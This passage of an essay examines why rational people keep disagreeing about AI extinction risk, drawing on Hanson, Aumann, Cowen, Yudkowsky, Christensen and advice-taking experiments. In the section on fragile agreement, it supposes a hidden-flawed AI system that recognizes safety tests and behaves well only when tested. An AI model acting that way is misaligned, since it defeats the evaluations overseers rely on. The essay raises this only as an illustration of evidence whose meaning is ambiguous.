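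The usual framework cannot pose this question, because it gives each person the same prior in every state. Hanson therefore enlarges the states, so that each one specifies both what the world is like and which prior each person received. A *pre-prior* is a probability distribution over these enlarged states. It represents what a person would have believed before learning which priors she and everyone else were going to have. Different people may have different pre-priors. Hanson's *pre-rationality condition* connects each person's pre-prior to her prior:

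q<sub>i</sub>(E | p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub>, …, p<sub>N</sub>) = p<sub>i</sub>(E)

Here q<sub>i</sub> is the pre-prior of person i, p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>N</sub> are the priors that the N people received, and E is any event. If person i updates her pre-prior on the fact that people received these priors, she must arrive at her actual prior. The condition treats how she acquired her prior as evidence.

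Suppose a fair coin toss determined Ana's and Ben's priors. It landed heads, so Ana gives an AI catastrophe a 25% probability and Ben gives it 1%. If it had landed tails, their priors would have been swapped. If Ana thinks the coin has no connection with the future of AI, her pre-prior must give a catastrophe the same probability after heads as after tails. But the condition requires 25% after heads and 1% after tails, so she cannot satisfy it.

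She can become pre-rational without changing her prior only if she believes that the coin flip somehow depended on the danger. Under her pre-prior, the probability of a catastrophe is then 13%, the average of 25% and 1%, and the probability that the coin landed heads given a catastrophe is 12.5/13, or about 96%. Ben's pre-prior has 1% after heads and 25% after tails, so for him the probability of heads given a catastrophe is about 4%. They therefore disagree about the coin as well as about AI. If they both accept that it was an ordinary coin, neither of them is pre-rational.

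The oddity would be clearer if Ana and Ben had separate coins. Ana would have to believe that her coin was connected with the facts about AI and that, once she knew her own prior, learning Ben's would give her no further information about them. Ben would have to believe the same about his coin and Ana's prior. Hanson's example is two astronomers who know the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. Neither can believe that nature was equally likely to have switched their priors whether the universe is finite or infinite. In his blog post, Hanson writes that each must think "my prior had special origins".

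Ordinary accounts of where attitudes come from don't support such a belief. Under Mendel's rules, siblings inherit their parents' genes by the same random process, so a child who will need pessimism is no more likely to inherit it. Some children may learn more than others from the adults around them, but that is a difference in information rather than in priors.

Hanson has shown only that pre-rational people with different priors must also disagree about where those priors came from, not that all priors must be equal. This claim is weaker than Harsanyi's, but it depends only on whether one person's beliefs are consistent with each other, so a permissivist can't answer it merely by pointing out that other people have other standards.

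### Whether pre-rationality is a fair demand

Nobody has ever held a pre-prior, and *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* asks why a conflict with one should change anyone's opinion. The essay discusses an example by Wei Dai in which a programmer flips a coin to decide whether a robot will expect other coins to land heads two thirds or one third of the time. The robot obeys every law of probability and knows how it got its prior, but Hanson's pre-rationality condition doesn't determine what it should believe instead. Hanson answered that a constraint can be worth having without a complete procedure for becoming rational. That is fair, but it doesn't give Ana and Ben a probability to use. Hanson suggests that people might rely on the average attitude of their species, but he doesn't show that the average is any closer to the truth.

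The condition may also demand too much. *Hansonian Pre-Rationality* describes an AI whose programmer was drunk when he set its level of optimism. At −100 it would expect world-ending danger everywhere, and at +100 it would expect heaven. Hanson's condition applies to every setting, so the AI must believe that if the programmer had chosen −100, the world would probably have been full of danger. It would be more natural to think that an AI with that setting would have been wrong. Similarly, a person may believe that another upbringing would have left her with absurd convictions, without suspecting that those convictions would then have been true.

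Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest people to warn of extinction from AI, rejects the demand for a different reason. According to *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, he holds that justification has to stop somewhere, so people need not abandon a prior just because a biased process produced it. This argument has some merit, because a person who discarded every belief with a doubtful origin would have no beliefs left for judging origins.

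These objections weaken the formal condition more than the intuition behind it. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* also describes a robot whose memory is occasionally altered by cosmic rays. If the robot finds that a ray has just changed one of its opinions, it should surely try to restore the old one. People who say they "just have different priors" about AI are claiming that their own priors don't need this kind of repair, and it is reasonable to ask them why.

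### When shared evidence removes the difference

Different priors matter less if evidence eventually outweighs them, and David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that it often does. Suppose that two Bayesians observe the same growing stream of evidence, and that neither gives probability zero to anything the other considers possible. Then both are certain that their probabilities will *merge*, meaning that the largest difference between their probabilities for any event the complete stream would settle will shrink to zero.

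Coin tosses show how this works. Ana has the prior from Aumann's coin example, with every bias equally likely, so her probability of heads after *h* heads in *n* tosses is again (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ben strongly expects a fair coin, as if he had already seen 49 heads and 49 tails, so his probability is (*h* + 50)/(*n* + 100). Suppose the coin lands heads 80% of the time:

| Tosses | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
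| 10 | 75.0% | 52.7% |
| 1,000 | 79.9% | 77.3% |
| 10,000 | 80.0% | 79.7% |

If Ben had been absolutely certain that the coin was fair, he would have stayed at 50% forever, so merging needs the condition about zero probabilities. In a chapter of Nielsen's *Essays on Learning and Induction* (2019), Nielsen and Rush Stewart argue that nothing justifies this condition, either as a standard of rationality or as a description of people. They show that with even a mild violation, two people's opinions can polarize while they see the same endless stream of evidence.

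The guarantee is also limited because each person's certainty that they will merge comes from the very priors whose influence is in question. Nielsen asked when an individual's probabilities converge in every case, not just with certainty under their own prior. He found that this happens only if the prior probabilities of what the person learns never become arbitrarily small. Even repeated tosses of a fair coin fail this condition, because each toss halves the probability of the exact sequence observed.

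Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz identified a problem closer to the AI dispute in *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement Under Bayesian Learning*. People are often unsure what a piece of evidence means, and they may then keep disagreeing however much of it they see. Suppose that Ana and Ben both give a system a 20% chance of having a hidden flaw. They agree that a sound system passes 99% of safety tests. They also agree that a flawed system passes only 60% if it can't recognize the tests, but behaves well and passes 99% if it can. Ana thinks there is a 30% chance that a flawed system can recognize the tests, and Ben thinks the chance is 1%.

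After many thousands of tests, the system has passed 99%. This rules out a flawed system that can't recognize tests. Ana multiplies her odds of a flaw, 1 to 4, by 0.3 and arrives at about 7%. Ben multiplies his by 0.01 and arrives at about 0.25%. They started with the same odds, saw the same results and made no mistakes, yet their estimates differ by a factor of 28. More tests of the same kind won't help. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem still holds, since both now give the system a 99% chance of passing the next test. But the tests never settle whether the system is flawed, and the theorem doesn't guarantee agreement on that question.

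Unlike coin tosses, extinction can happen at most once, nobody could learn from it afterwards, and its absence is weak evidence. Suppose one hypothesis puts the risk of extinction from AI at 20%, spread evenly over 75 years, and another puts it at zero. Surviving the first ten years has a probability of 97% under the first hypothesis and 100% under the second, so it lowers the odds of the first by only 3%. Even if humanity survived all 75 years, those odds would fall by only a fifth.

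People can look instead at more frequent events, such as accidents with AI systems, failed safety tests and the speed at which companies adopt new models. Forecasts of similar events can converge quickly as this evidence comes in. But to learn about extinction from it, people need a view about how smaller failures relate to extinction, and Ana and Ben still disagreed on that kind of question after their tests.

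### Two starting points in the AI dispute

The forecasters in the 2023 exchange seemed to argue from different starting points. Skeptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants found it natural to expect that more capable species displace less capable ones. These assumptions can look like priors that further argument would not change.

Strictly, neither assumption is a prior, since nobody could hold either before knowing anything about the world. A person who expects slow change has usually seen new technologies take decades to spread and predicted disasters fail to arrive. A person who thinks about displacement has in mind the animals and other kinds of human that disappeared after modern humans spread across the world. Both assumptions are conclusions from evidence, all of which both sides can examine. They could check how often change was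 slow, and how many less capable species survived alongside humans or even prospered.

The records alone can't show which of them AI belongs with. AI is a technology that companies sell, like earlier ones, but it may also come to exceed human abilities, which no earlier technology did. Disagreement about how much weight to give each resemblance is much closer to a difference in priors. Like Ana and Ben's disagreement about the tests, it determines how each person interprets new observations. Someone who sees AI as an ordinary product may take a year of smooth deployment as evidence of safety, while someone who thinks of displacement may reply that the less capable side has no trouble until the other side is strong enough.

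Still, a difference in weights would have to be enormous to explain the whole gap. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk is 0.1% if AI resembles earlier technologies and 50% if it resembles the arrival of a more capable species. Someone who gives the species comparison a 40% chance of being right would put the risk at about 20%, the median of the worried group after the exchange. To reach the skeptics' 0.12%, they would have to give it a chance of about 1 in 2,500. Few people could defend that much confidence as a mere starting point. More probably, many skeptics would put the risk far below 50% even if the species comparison were right, because they expect people to notice the danger and respond, which is a claim about institutions that evidence can bear on.

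Hanson's question about origins applies to any remaining difference in weights. Superforecasters earned their reputations in tournaments, where expecting little change is often a good strategy. Many specialists in AI risk chose their work because they already found the danger plausible. Superforecasters can cite their scores as evidence that they are more reliable, and specialists can cite their knowledge of the technology. Researchers can investigate whether accuracy on questions that resolve within a year or two carries over to rare events decades away, and whether technical knowledge improves forecasts. But a forecaster who admits that a different first job would have given her the opposite starting point, even if AI were exactly as dangerous, needs some other reason to trust the one she has.

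## Disagreement between people who know they make mistakes

Aumann suggested that people who knowingly disagree may each be blaming the other's errors. Blaming errors doesn't by itself justify disagreement over AI risk, because both sides make them. A skeptic who dismisses a worried expert's estimate as a miscalculation needs some reason to think that her errors are worse than his.

### How far mistakes justify holding back

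Robin Hanson calls someone a *Bayesian wannabe* if she lacks the computing power to be an ideal Bayesian but wants her estimates to be as close as possible to those she would hold if she were one. Her error is her actual estimate minus the one an ideal Bayesian with her prior and information would give.

In *A Model Disagreement*, Hanson worked out how two people who know they make mistakes should respond to each other. They take turns estimating a quantity. Before each report, the speaker gets a new clue, remembers only the last two reports, and makes a random thinking error whose typical size both of them know. Ideal Bayesians would give no weight to their own last report because the other person has already taken it into account, but people who make thinking errors should give it some weight because the other person may have done so incorrectly. If the thinking errors vary as much as the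 new clues, each person ends up giving a weight of 0.57 to the other's last report and 0.39 to their own.

Suppose Ana's last report was 10 and Ben answered 0, where 0 is what both expected at the start. With those weights, Ana's next report will be 3.9 on average, and Ben's next about 2.2. An onlooker can predict that Ana will stay above Ben for a while, so mistakes do justify some disagreement, but the gap shrinks from 10 to less than 2 within two replies. If Ben's errors have four times the variance of Ana's, she gives her own last report about twice the weight of his, and he gives hers three times the weight of his own. Both trust Ana's reports more, so the difference in skill doesn't sustain their disagreement.

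Errors can do more damage when they accumulate. *Consensus and Disagreement* (2023) models people in a network who repeatedly average their neighbors' reports and choose how much weight to keep on their own first opinion. If nobody mishears or misprocesses anything, they do best to keep no weight on it, and they reach a consensus. If they do make such errors, keeping some weight on their first opinions can make them more accurate, and they may then go on disagreeing even though each wants only to be accurate. This may describe how most of the public follows the AI debate, through headlines and posts about what other people said. The model fits less well when people talk for eight weeks and can ask each other what they meant.

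Errors can also spread from one person to another instead of causing disagreement. In a story from *Deludedly Agreeing to Agree* (2013), Bob misinterprets a signal, and by the third day he and Anne both take the wrong state for the true one. The paper shows that people who may hold false beliefs still can't agree to disagree under fairly broad conditions. The disagreements Lederman constructed therefore require more than the possibility of error.

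### What wannabes would have to disagree about

In *For Bayesian wannabes, are disagreements not about information?*, Hanson (2003) proved a general result about people who want to be Bayesians with a common prior but lack the computing power. The result assumes they agree that their estimates meet certain easily checked consistency constraints. For example, someone who believes that her estimates run 10 points too high on average should subtract 10 points. Under these conditions, two people can agree to disagree about a quantity only if they also agree to disagree, to a similar degree, about an average error. Hanson (1997) had announced an early draft on a mailing list under the title "Disagreements are about Computation, Not Information".

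We can see why by repeating Aumann's calculation with errors included. Suppose it is common knowledge that Ana puts the probability of a hidden flaw at 40% and Ben puts it at 10%. Let M again be the smallest self-evident set that contains the true state, and let *x* be the probability of a flaw given M. An ideal Bayesian's estimates would average *x* over M, whatever their private information. Ana's estimates average 40%, so her average error is 40% − *x*, and Ben's is 10% − *x*.

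| Probability of a flaw given M | Ana's average error | Ben's average error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +30 points | 0 |
| 20% | +20 points | −10 points |
| 40% | 0 | −30 points |

Even if neither Ana nor Ben can calculate *x*, both can see that their average errors differ by 30 points whatever its value is. If Ana thought her average error was +20 points, she would have lowered her estimate by 20 points. She hasn't, so she must think her average error is zero and Ben's is −30. Ben must think his is zero and Ana's is +30. They therefore disagree about each person's average error by 30 points, as much as they disagree about the flaw.

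Private information doesn't help either of them with this new question. Suppose that *x* is 20% and that Ana has seen a test result that Ben hasn't. Within M, a flag and a pass are equally likely. An ideal Bayesian would go to 35% after a flag and 5% after a pass. Ana says 40% either way, so her error is 5 points after a flag and 35 points after a pass. Her actual error depends on which result she saw, but her average error across the two possible results is 20 points in either case. Hanson calls such a quantity *state-independent*. Like a distant digit of pi, it has to be calculated, and nothing that only Ana has observed helps her calculate it better than Ben can.

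The theorem doesn't forbid disagreement about average errors. To rule that out, Cowen and Hanson add the premise that the two people would not agree to disagree about anything state-independent. This premise can be doubted. Mathematicians who have read the same papers may differ in how confident they are of an unproved conjecture because they have tried different calculations. Cowen and Hanson answer that opinions depend on a person's style of analysis, assumptions and recent thoughts, and that someone who doesn't know which of these are most reliable should want to average over those of many people.

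This answer works as long as Ana has no reason to think her own calculations are better. If she has a good forecasting record, for example, that record is a fact about the world that she can show Ben. But she can't assume without evidence that she reasons better and still claim to share his prior.

### The charge of dishonesty

People may make that assumption. A *self-favoring prior* is a belief, held before any evidence, that one reasons better than others. Cowen and Hanson argue that such priors would explain why people knowingly disagree about facts, which honest truth-seekers with a common prior would not do. But people condemn self-favoring priors in others, so Cowen and Hanson conclude that typical disagreements are dishonest by the disputants' own standards.

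"Dishonest" here is closer to "hypocritical" than to "lying". It describes disagreements that arise mainly because people violate the standards of rationality they profess and apply to others. Self-deception hides the violation from them, so a man who thinks highly of his own judgment will explain that opinion by pointing to a project that went well.

Few would deny that people often knowingly disagree. Cowen and Hanson add that highly intelligent people seem to disagree as often as others, and that people are more often ashamed of agreeing too easily than of disagreeing. They offer these as widely recognized patterns, some of which may be wrong. The 2023 exchange provides measurements for AI risk.

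The claim that honest truth-seekers would not disagree has the same weaknesses as the theorems behind it. Cowen and Hanson argue that the claim can apply even to people with many biases, as long as they also have a "rational core". They compare such a person to a company with many irrational employees, whose chief executive treats their reports as data and corrects for their biases before making any official statement. Two such companies would not knowingly contradict each other, provided each knew that the other had such an executive. But people in a bitter dispute often doubt that their opponents have a rational core.

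Self-favoring priors could produce a great deal of disagreement. Human DNA is far too short to encode a separate opinion on every topic that people argue about, but it could encode the belief that one reasons better than others. Moods, first impressions and the framing of a topic then push each person's opinion in a random direction, and this belief keeps them from giving up that opinion when they meet someone who disagrees. The explanation is simple, but it would fit almost any disagreement. It doesn't explain why specialists in AI risk tend to give higher estimates than superforecasters, because random influences should largely cancel out within each group. The members of each group must also have something in common, such as evidence, standards or a career.

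Cowen and Hanson infer people's standards from their complaints. People object to a school administrator who favors his own son for an award, and to a judge who won't withdraw from a case in which he has an interest. People would probably also smile at the sociologists in one survey, almost half of whom expected to become one of the top ten leaders in their field. Critics usually accept that such people are sincere but think their beliefs lack good reasons.

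Cowen and Hanson think these complaints rest on a principle they call *indexical independence*. Once we have described John's and Mary's experience, intelligence and education fully enough, which of them "I" happen to be shouldn't affect a prediction of who is right. John's self-favoring prior violates this principle because it favors John but would favor Mary if he were Mary. Such priors also have trouble with Hanson's pre-rationality condition. The inference from the complaints to the principle is plausible but loose, since someone can object to a biased judge without accepting that every prior must be impartial. Still, hardly anybody would publicly defend an opinion about AI by saying that it is more likely to be true because it is their own.

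Cowen and Hanson leave one way out, which is to openly embrace self-favoring priors and stop criticizing other people for theirs. They also conclude that most people do not fundamentally seek the truth. As evidence, they note that academics who accept that disagreement is irrational still disagree, and that many academics told them that trying to disagree less would feel dishonest or risk paralyzing self-doubt. This is weak evidence, because a person can accept the theorem but doubt that his colleagues meet its assumptions.

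Cowen and Hanson reach the same conclusion with a rough calculation. Suppose that one in ten thousand of two million academics sought only the truth and kept to these standards, and that each academic had a thousand long conversations. About ten pairs should then have recognized each other and stopped disagreeing dishonestly. Cowen and Hanson know of no such pair, but they don't describe any systematic search for one.

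### Seeing bias in other people

Psychologists have found better evidence that people favor themselves. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) asked participants how susceptible they and the average American were to eight biases. On the whole, participants rated themselves as less susceptible. In another of the studies, people who had rated themselves better than average read about the tendency to do so, and most still insisted their ratings were accurate or too modest.

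Pronin and colleagues used small samples, but a 2021 replication found that people rated themselves a full standard deviation less biased than others. They also rated themselves about a third of a standard deviation lower on ordinary shortcomings, such as procrastination, a difference the original studies had not found. So general self-flattery may explain part of the blind spot, but the gap for biases was larger.

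Professional training doesn't remove the blind spot. The scientists surveyed in *Biases in ecological research* rated the risk of bias much lower in their own studies than in those of others in their field, and this gap was twice as large among senior scientists as among those early in their careers. Knowing about biases may even make things worse. Drawing on a review in *Science*, Hanson (2008) concludes in *In bias, meta is max* that people who are more aware of biases are more inclined to blame a disagreement on the other side's biases. Wang and Jeon (2020), in *Bias in bias recognition*, found that the gap was especially large among people who strongly believe that biases exist. So forecasters and AI researchers who have read a lot about biases can't take that as proof that they have fewer of them.

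*Researchers find everyone has a bias blind spot* (2015) reports that people who think they are less biased than their peers are worse at judging whether advice is useful. The Association for Psychological Science says two people who each see the other as irrational can get into a "spiral of conflict".

But the blind spot seems less fixed than an inherited prior would be. Cruz and Mata (2025), in *Motivated bias blind spot*, report that people admit to more or less bias depending on how desirable the bias is. In the last of Wang and Jeon's three studies, the gap dissipated when people made predictions about themselves and others at the same time. *Do People Believe They Are Less Predictable Than Others?* reports a similar result for the related belief that one's own life is harder to predict than other people's. That difference was much weaker or absent when people judged themselves and others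 together.

Some people reason better than others, and some, such as superforecasters, have scores to show it. Cowen and Hanson accept this and give the example of two witnesses who see a car speed away. If Mary has perfect eyesight and John is nearsighted, both should trust Mary's impression more than John's. When two people recognize that one of them is the better judge, they come to agree on an opinion close to that person's. Superior judgment can justify a lasting disagreement only if one person refuses to accept good evidence of it. The findings about the blind spot are averages, so we can't use them to determine which of two particular people is refusing.

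### Yudkowsky's case against modesty

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued with Hanson about the future of AI in 2008, accepts that ideal reasoners would agree, but he rejects what he calls *modest epistemology*, a policy that some people infer from this. Roughly, the policy is that people should not trust their own reasoning more than other people's, because nearly everyone thinks well of their own methods.

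His main objection is that the modest approach discards evidence. Someone who knows Bayes' rule and has practiced correcting for biases should ask how accurate people with that knowledge and practice are. The modest approach would have her ask only about the accuracy of people who believe in their own methods, a group that includes crackpots.

Yudkowsky argues that such a rule leads to absurd results. People are asleep for about a third of their lives, and dreamers often believe they are awake. If your only evidence were that you seem to be awake, you would have to assign a probability of about a third to being asleep now. A superintelligent machine would have to conclude that it was a psychiatric patient, because everyone who has believed himself far more intelligent than any human has so far been wrong. An atheist who recommends deference also has to explain why he doesn't defer to the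 majority who believe in God. Yudkowsky admits that a crackpot could also claim to have good methods, but he thinks any advice about reasoning can be misused.

Yudkowsky does defer to some people. His colleague Anna Salamon once wanted to improvise a lesson on sunk costs, the mistake of persisting with something because one has already invested in it. He insisted on writing a careful script, which took two months and failed. He had heard her reasons but still trusted his own judgment of which of them was more likely to be right. He concluded that he was no better than she at judging this, and he now hesitates to disagree with her once each has understood the other's reasons. He thinks one learns from experience that another person is an equal in this respect, and he doesn't expect the average person to be his equal.

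Hanson could accept most of this. His theorem applies when two people already know each other's opinions and still disagree, and it doesn't require anyone to ignore evidence about himself or adopt the majority's opinion. The examples of the dreamer and the psychiatric patient work because one side clearly lacks evidence that the other has. But a skeptic and a worried expert can both point to training, reading and past successes. Because of the blind spot, a claim to have studied biases is also much weaker evidence than a record of accurate judgments.

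Yudkowsky could reply that people don't need such a record to reject an argument when they can see its flaw. This is true of plain mistakes, but the two sides in the AI dispute disagree about which arguments contain them. He also says he would take modesty more seriously if its advocates outperformed others. In forecasting tournaments, a careful average of many people's forecasts tends to beat nearly every individual forecaster. By his own test, this should count in favor of modesty, at least for questions that resolve soon.

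### Conciliating or standing firm

Philosophers discuss a simpler case, in which two people have the same evidence and seem equally competent, leaving aside the question they disagree on. On *conciliatory* views, each should move a long way toward the other's opinion, while on *steadfast* views, each may keep much of their original confidence. Moving toward the middle makes more sense here than it did for Ana and Ben after their separate tests, because neither person has new evidence to give the other.

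Christensen (2013), in *Epistemic Modesty Defended*, describes a doctor who makes a confident diagnosis, then learns that she is severely sleep-deprived and that many sober colleagues have reached a contrary diagnosis from the same symptoms and tests. Christensen thinks she would be irrational to stay as confident, even if her diagnosis is correct. A steadfast philosopher may say that her original reasons also support the conclusion that her colleagues are mistaken. Christensen objects that this begs the question, because anyone who happens to be right could say the same.

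Conciliation seems to undermine itself, however, since many good philosophers reject it. Christensen imagines that Connie is 99% confident of conciliation and Steadman is equally confident of steadfastness. After they talk, Connie conciliates and drops to about 50%. But she now gives steadfastness an even chance of being right, and steadfastness would have let her stay at 99%. If she averages what the two views recommend, she goes up to about 75%. That makes her favor conciliation again, so she goes down to about 62%, and so on. Her confidence settles near two thirds, but it is still odd that the more probable she thinks conciliation is, the less confident of it she ought to be.

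The philosopher Adam Elga argued that this makes conciliation inconsistent. If conciliation makes Connie doubt conciliation, she should presumably stop following it fully on other topics too, so it requires her both to follow it and not to. Elga's solution was to conciliate about almost everything except the right response to disagreement. Christensen finds this unsatisfying, because philosophers are no less fallible on that topic than on others. He also points out that Elga's argument would refute much milder rules. One such rule is that you should become less confident in your answer to a complex question if you have thought about it for ten minutes and then learn that many people, most of them smarter than you, have thought about it at length and independently reached the opposite conclusion. Someone could raise doubts about that rule as well, and the same argument would then apply to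 it.

Christensen thinks the trouble comes from two ideals that are both correct. People should take evidence of their own errors seriously, and they should keep their confidence in line with what they think the evidence supports. Someone who has reason to doubt one of these ideals may have to violate one or the other whatever she believes. Christensen accepts that this rules out a tidy formula for rational belief. It may even be rational to be less than certain of a logical truth after an expert has denied it.

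This seems a good defense against the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't tell Connie how far to change her view or whom to count as an equal. In the AI dispute, each side has a ready explanation of why the other is not its equal.

### Common charges in the AI dispute

People typically explain the disagreement by saying that the other side has a financial interest, is loyal to its group, lacks technical knowledge, or has the wrong attitude to theory. To justify a lasting disagreement this way, they have to show that the other side errs more than their own, and by a large enough margin. The two sides' median forecasts at the end of the 2023 exchange differ by a factor of about 200 in odds. If equal and opposite biases explained this gap, each side would be distorting the odds by a factor of about 14.

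If financial interest biases people's forecasts of AI risk, it should do so in a predictable direction. An employee with shares in an AI company may gain from playing down the danger, and someone paid by a safety charity may gain from playing it up. Doctors tend to think that gifts from drug companies sway their colleagues but not themselves, so either person's denial of bias is weak evidence. Researchers could test for the bias by comparing people's forecasts before and after they take or leave such jobs, and by checking whether those with a stake err in the predicted direction on questions that have since resolved. Even a bias that doubled the odds people give would explain little of the gap between their forecasts.

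Group loyalty is also said to cause error, and it makes the opinions within a group less independent. A hundred colleagues who repeat each other's estimates provide much less evidence than a hundred people who reached theirs separately. But people also join groups because they already agree with them, in which case membership shows little about bias. To find out whether loyalty changed members' views, researchers would need estimates from before they joined. They could also test whether members answer differently when anonymous.

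The complaint that skeptics don't understand the technology could mean that they lack facts or that they make more errors even when they have the same facts. A specialist can supply the missing facts. To test whether skeptics make more errors, researchers could give specialists and generalists the same briefing and score their forecasts on technical questions that resolve within a year. Specialists and superforecasters already make similar forecasts about the pace of AI progress, which suggests that differences in technical knowledge explain little of their disagreement about catastrophe.

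People can easily choose whichever charge suits them, so they should settle on the signs of bias before looking at who shows them. Besides self-interest, Cowen and Hanson suggest several signs, including strong emotion, an inability to state supporting arguments and an unwillingness to consider contrary ones, although they say these need further research. They also warn that self-deceivers will emphasize different signs in different disputes. Given what Wang and Jeon found, it would help to have each participant rate both sides on every sign in the same sitting.

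The charge about theory is the hardest to test because it concerns how far to trust a method, long arguments about unprecedented events, more than it concerns a person. In principle, someone could measure how often such arguments have been right by collecting past predictions of this kind under a rule both sides accept in advance, and adding the predictions theorists made about AI systems before anybody could test them. The two sides would probably argue about which cases belong in the collection, and those who most distrust theory could still say that a good record on small predictions reveals little about extinction. But without such a record, skeptics who discount theory and experts who rely on it are both assuming an error rate that nobody has measured.

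## Laboratory experiments on learning from other people's opinions

An experimenter can give subjects a common prior by tossing a coin in front of them to choose one of two urns. Each subject then draws a ball from that urn in private. If they still disagree after exchanging reports for long enough, the cause must be how they reason or what they assume about each other.

### Pooling information through a public statistic

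McKelvey and Page (1990), in *Public and private information*, tested a version of the dialogue between ideal reasoners in which people see only a summary of everyone's answers. Subjects started with private information and acted on it. The experimenters published a statistic summarizing the actions, the subjects acted again, and the process repeated. Perfect Bayesians would continue until their opinions were common knowledge, and in this model they would by then have pooled all their information.

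In an invented example, Ana, Ben and Cleo each run the earlier test on a system with an even chance of a hidden flaw, so each reports 80% after a flag and 20% after a pass. If the published average is 60%, there must have been two flags and one pass. Everyone can then work out that the odds of a flaw are 4 to 1, and all three report 80% in the next round.

McKelvey and Page found that the theory roughly predicted what their subjects did. But the subjects drew inferences clearly less efficiently than perfect Bayesians would have, and they pooled only some of their information. (Anyone who uses the paper's figures should also read *Correction to McKelvey and Page*, a two-page note that Hanson (1996) published in the same journal.)

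Pooling can be incomplete even when some subjects reason well. Suppose Ana is a perfect Bayesian, but the others are timid and say 70% after a flag and 30% after a pass. If Ana and Ben saw flags and Cleo saw a pass, the average is 60%, as before. If all three saw flags, it is about 73%, which three perfect Bayesians could never produce. Ana then has to guess who is reporting badly and by how much, and she may reasonably learn less from the average than the theory predicts. So even with a common prior, the experiment can't fully separate bad reasoning from doubt about other people's reasoning.

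What people can express also affects how much they learn from each other. Plott and Sunder (1988), in *Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets*, ran three series of markets in which participants held different pieces of information. Theory predicted the same result in all three, but trading pooled the information efficiently in only two. Participants could trade a separate security for every possible state in one of these, and all had the same preferences in the other. Forsythe and Lundholm (1990), in *Information Aggregation in an Experimental Market*, also found evidence of successful pooling in markets they had designed to favor the theory. So people can sometimes learn a good deal from each other's behavior without hearing any reasons, but they don't do so reliably.

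### How much weight people give to advice

Psychologists usually study a simpler situation, in which one person answers a question, sees somebody else's answer, and may then revise their own. The experimenters don't control the prior, since people bring their own general knowledge, but they know the correct answer and can measure exactly how much each person revises.

In the first study of Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, 30 students estimated the dates of 15 historical events. A computer then showed them each question again, with their own answer and that of another student, drawn at random from an earlier study. They could revise as they liked, and they earned a small bonus for every final answer with a below-average error. Yaniv calculated

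weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

A person might first date the opening of the Suez Canal to 1905, then see an adviser's estimate of 1830 and settle on 1885. That person has moved 20 of the 75 years toward the advice, giving it a weight of 0.27, which was also the average in the study. Since the advisers were about as accurate as the students they advised, a weight near 0.50 would have been reasonable, but 28 of the 30 students averaged less than that. Yaniv cites an earlier experiment by Nigel Harvey and Ilan Fischer in which people doing a different task moved 20 to 30% of the way toward the advice.

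However, few people move about a quarter of the way each time. In 58% of cases the students gave the advice a weight of roughly 0.3 or less, and in 22% they gave it 0.7 or more. This fits Soll and Larrick's (2009) finding that people tend either to choose one of the two estimates or to average them. Soll and Larrick were surprised to find that averaging was more effective.

Underweighting advice made the students' estimates only slightly less accurate. Their average error still fell from 56 years to 45, about 20%. Yaniv calculated that the best weight would have averaged 0.44, which was 0.17 higher than the students' average, but that adding 0.17 to every weight would have reduced the remaining error by only a few percent, too little to be statistically significant.

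If a person's own estimate and the advice are equally accurate and their errors are independent, giving the advice weight *w* multiplies the person's typical error by √((1 − *w*)² + *w*²). A weight of 0.27 reduces the error by 22%, which is about three-quarters of the 29% reduction from the ideal weight of 0.50.

People lose much more accuracy by underweighting advice when they have many advisers. *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions* (Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, 2012) reports that people give other opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight of them. With eight equally accurate and independent advisers, a total weight of 0.27 would reduce a person's typical error by 26%, while weighting all nine opinions equally would reduce it by two thirds. Participants in *Are We Wise About the Wisdom of Crowds* rated larger groups as more accurate than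 smaller ones, so people aren't simply unaware that groups do better.

### What is left of a disagreement

Suppose that Ana puts a probability at 60% and Ben puts it at 20%, and that each moves 30% of the way towards the other's latest number every time they compare estimates:

| Revisions | Ana | Ben | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| 1 | 48% | 32% | 16 points |
| 2 | 43.2% | 36.8% | 6.4 points |
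| 3 | 41.3% | 38.7% | 2.6 points |

Each of them closes 30% of the gap, so one revision leaves 40% of it. After five revisions they are less than half a point apart. Underweighting explains why people still disagree after hearing each other's opinions once, as in most of these experiments, but it can't by itself explain a disagreement that lasts for weeks. A disagreement lasts that long only if at least one of them stops responding to the other's opinion, perhaps because he thinks he has already taken it into account.

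By the same measure, the two sides seem to have moved little in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 exchange. The logarithm of the odds is a sensible scale here because going from 0.1% to 0.2% then counts about as much as going from 10% to 18%. If the two medians, 25% and 0.10%, had each moved 30% of the way towards the other on this scale, they would have ended at about 5.5% and 0.6%. They ended at 20% and 0.12%, having moved about 5% and 3% of the way. Medians can hide larger movements by individuals, but both suggest that the participants gave less weight to eight weeks of argument than the students gave to a stranger's guess about the Suez Canal.

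Yaniv's second study offers one possible reason. The computer chose advice that was close to the student's own answer, moderately far from it, or very far from it (24, 50 and 94 years away on average). The more knowledgeable half of the students gave less weight to advice the further it was from their own answer (0.33, 0.27 and 0.17), while the less knowledgeable half showed no clear decline (0.44, 0.53 and 0.49). *Using advice from multiple sources to revise and improve judgments* reports that people who see several opinions likewise discount those far from their own. This can be sensible, since a wild estimate is more likely to be a mistake. But a large gap also makes it more likely that one's own estimate is the wild one, and people who always discount distant opinions ignore that possibility.

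### Why people hold on to their own opinions

People may underweight advice because they overrate their own judgment, because they can recall their own reasons but not the adviser's, or because they have good grounds to doubt the adviser's competence. In disagreements about AI risk, better access to the other side's reasons should help people who lack those reasons, but it should do little for people who are overconfident. People with justified doubts about the other side's competence are not making a mistake that needs correcting.

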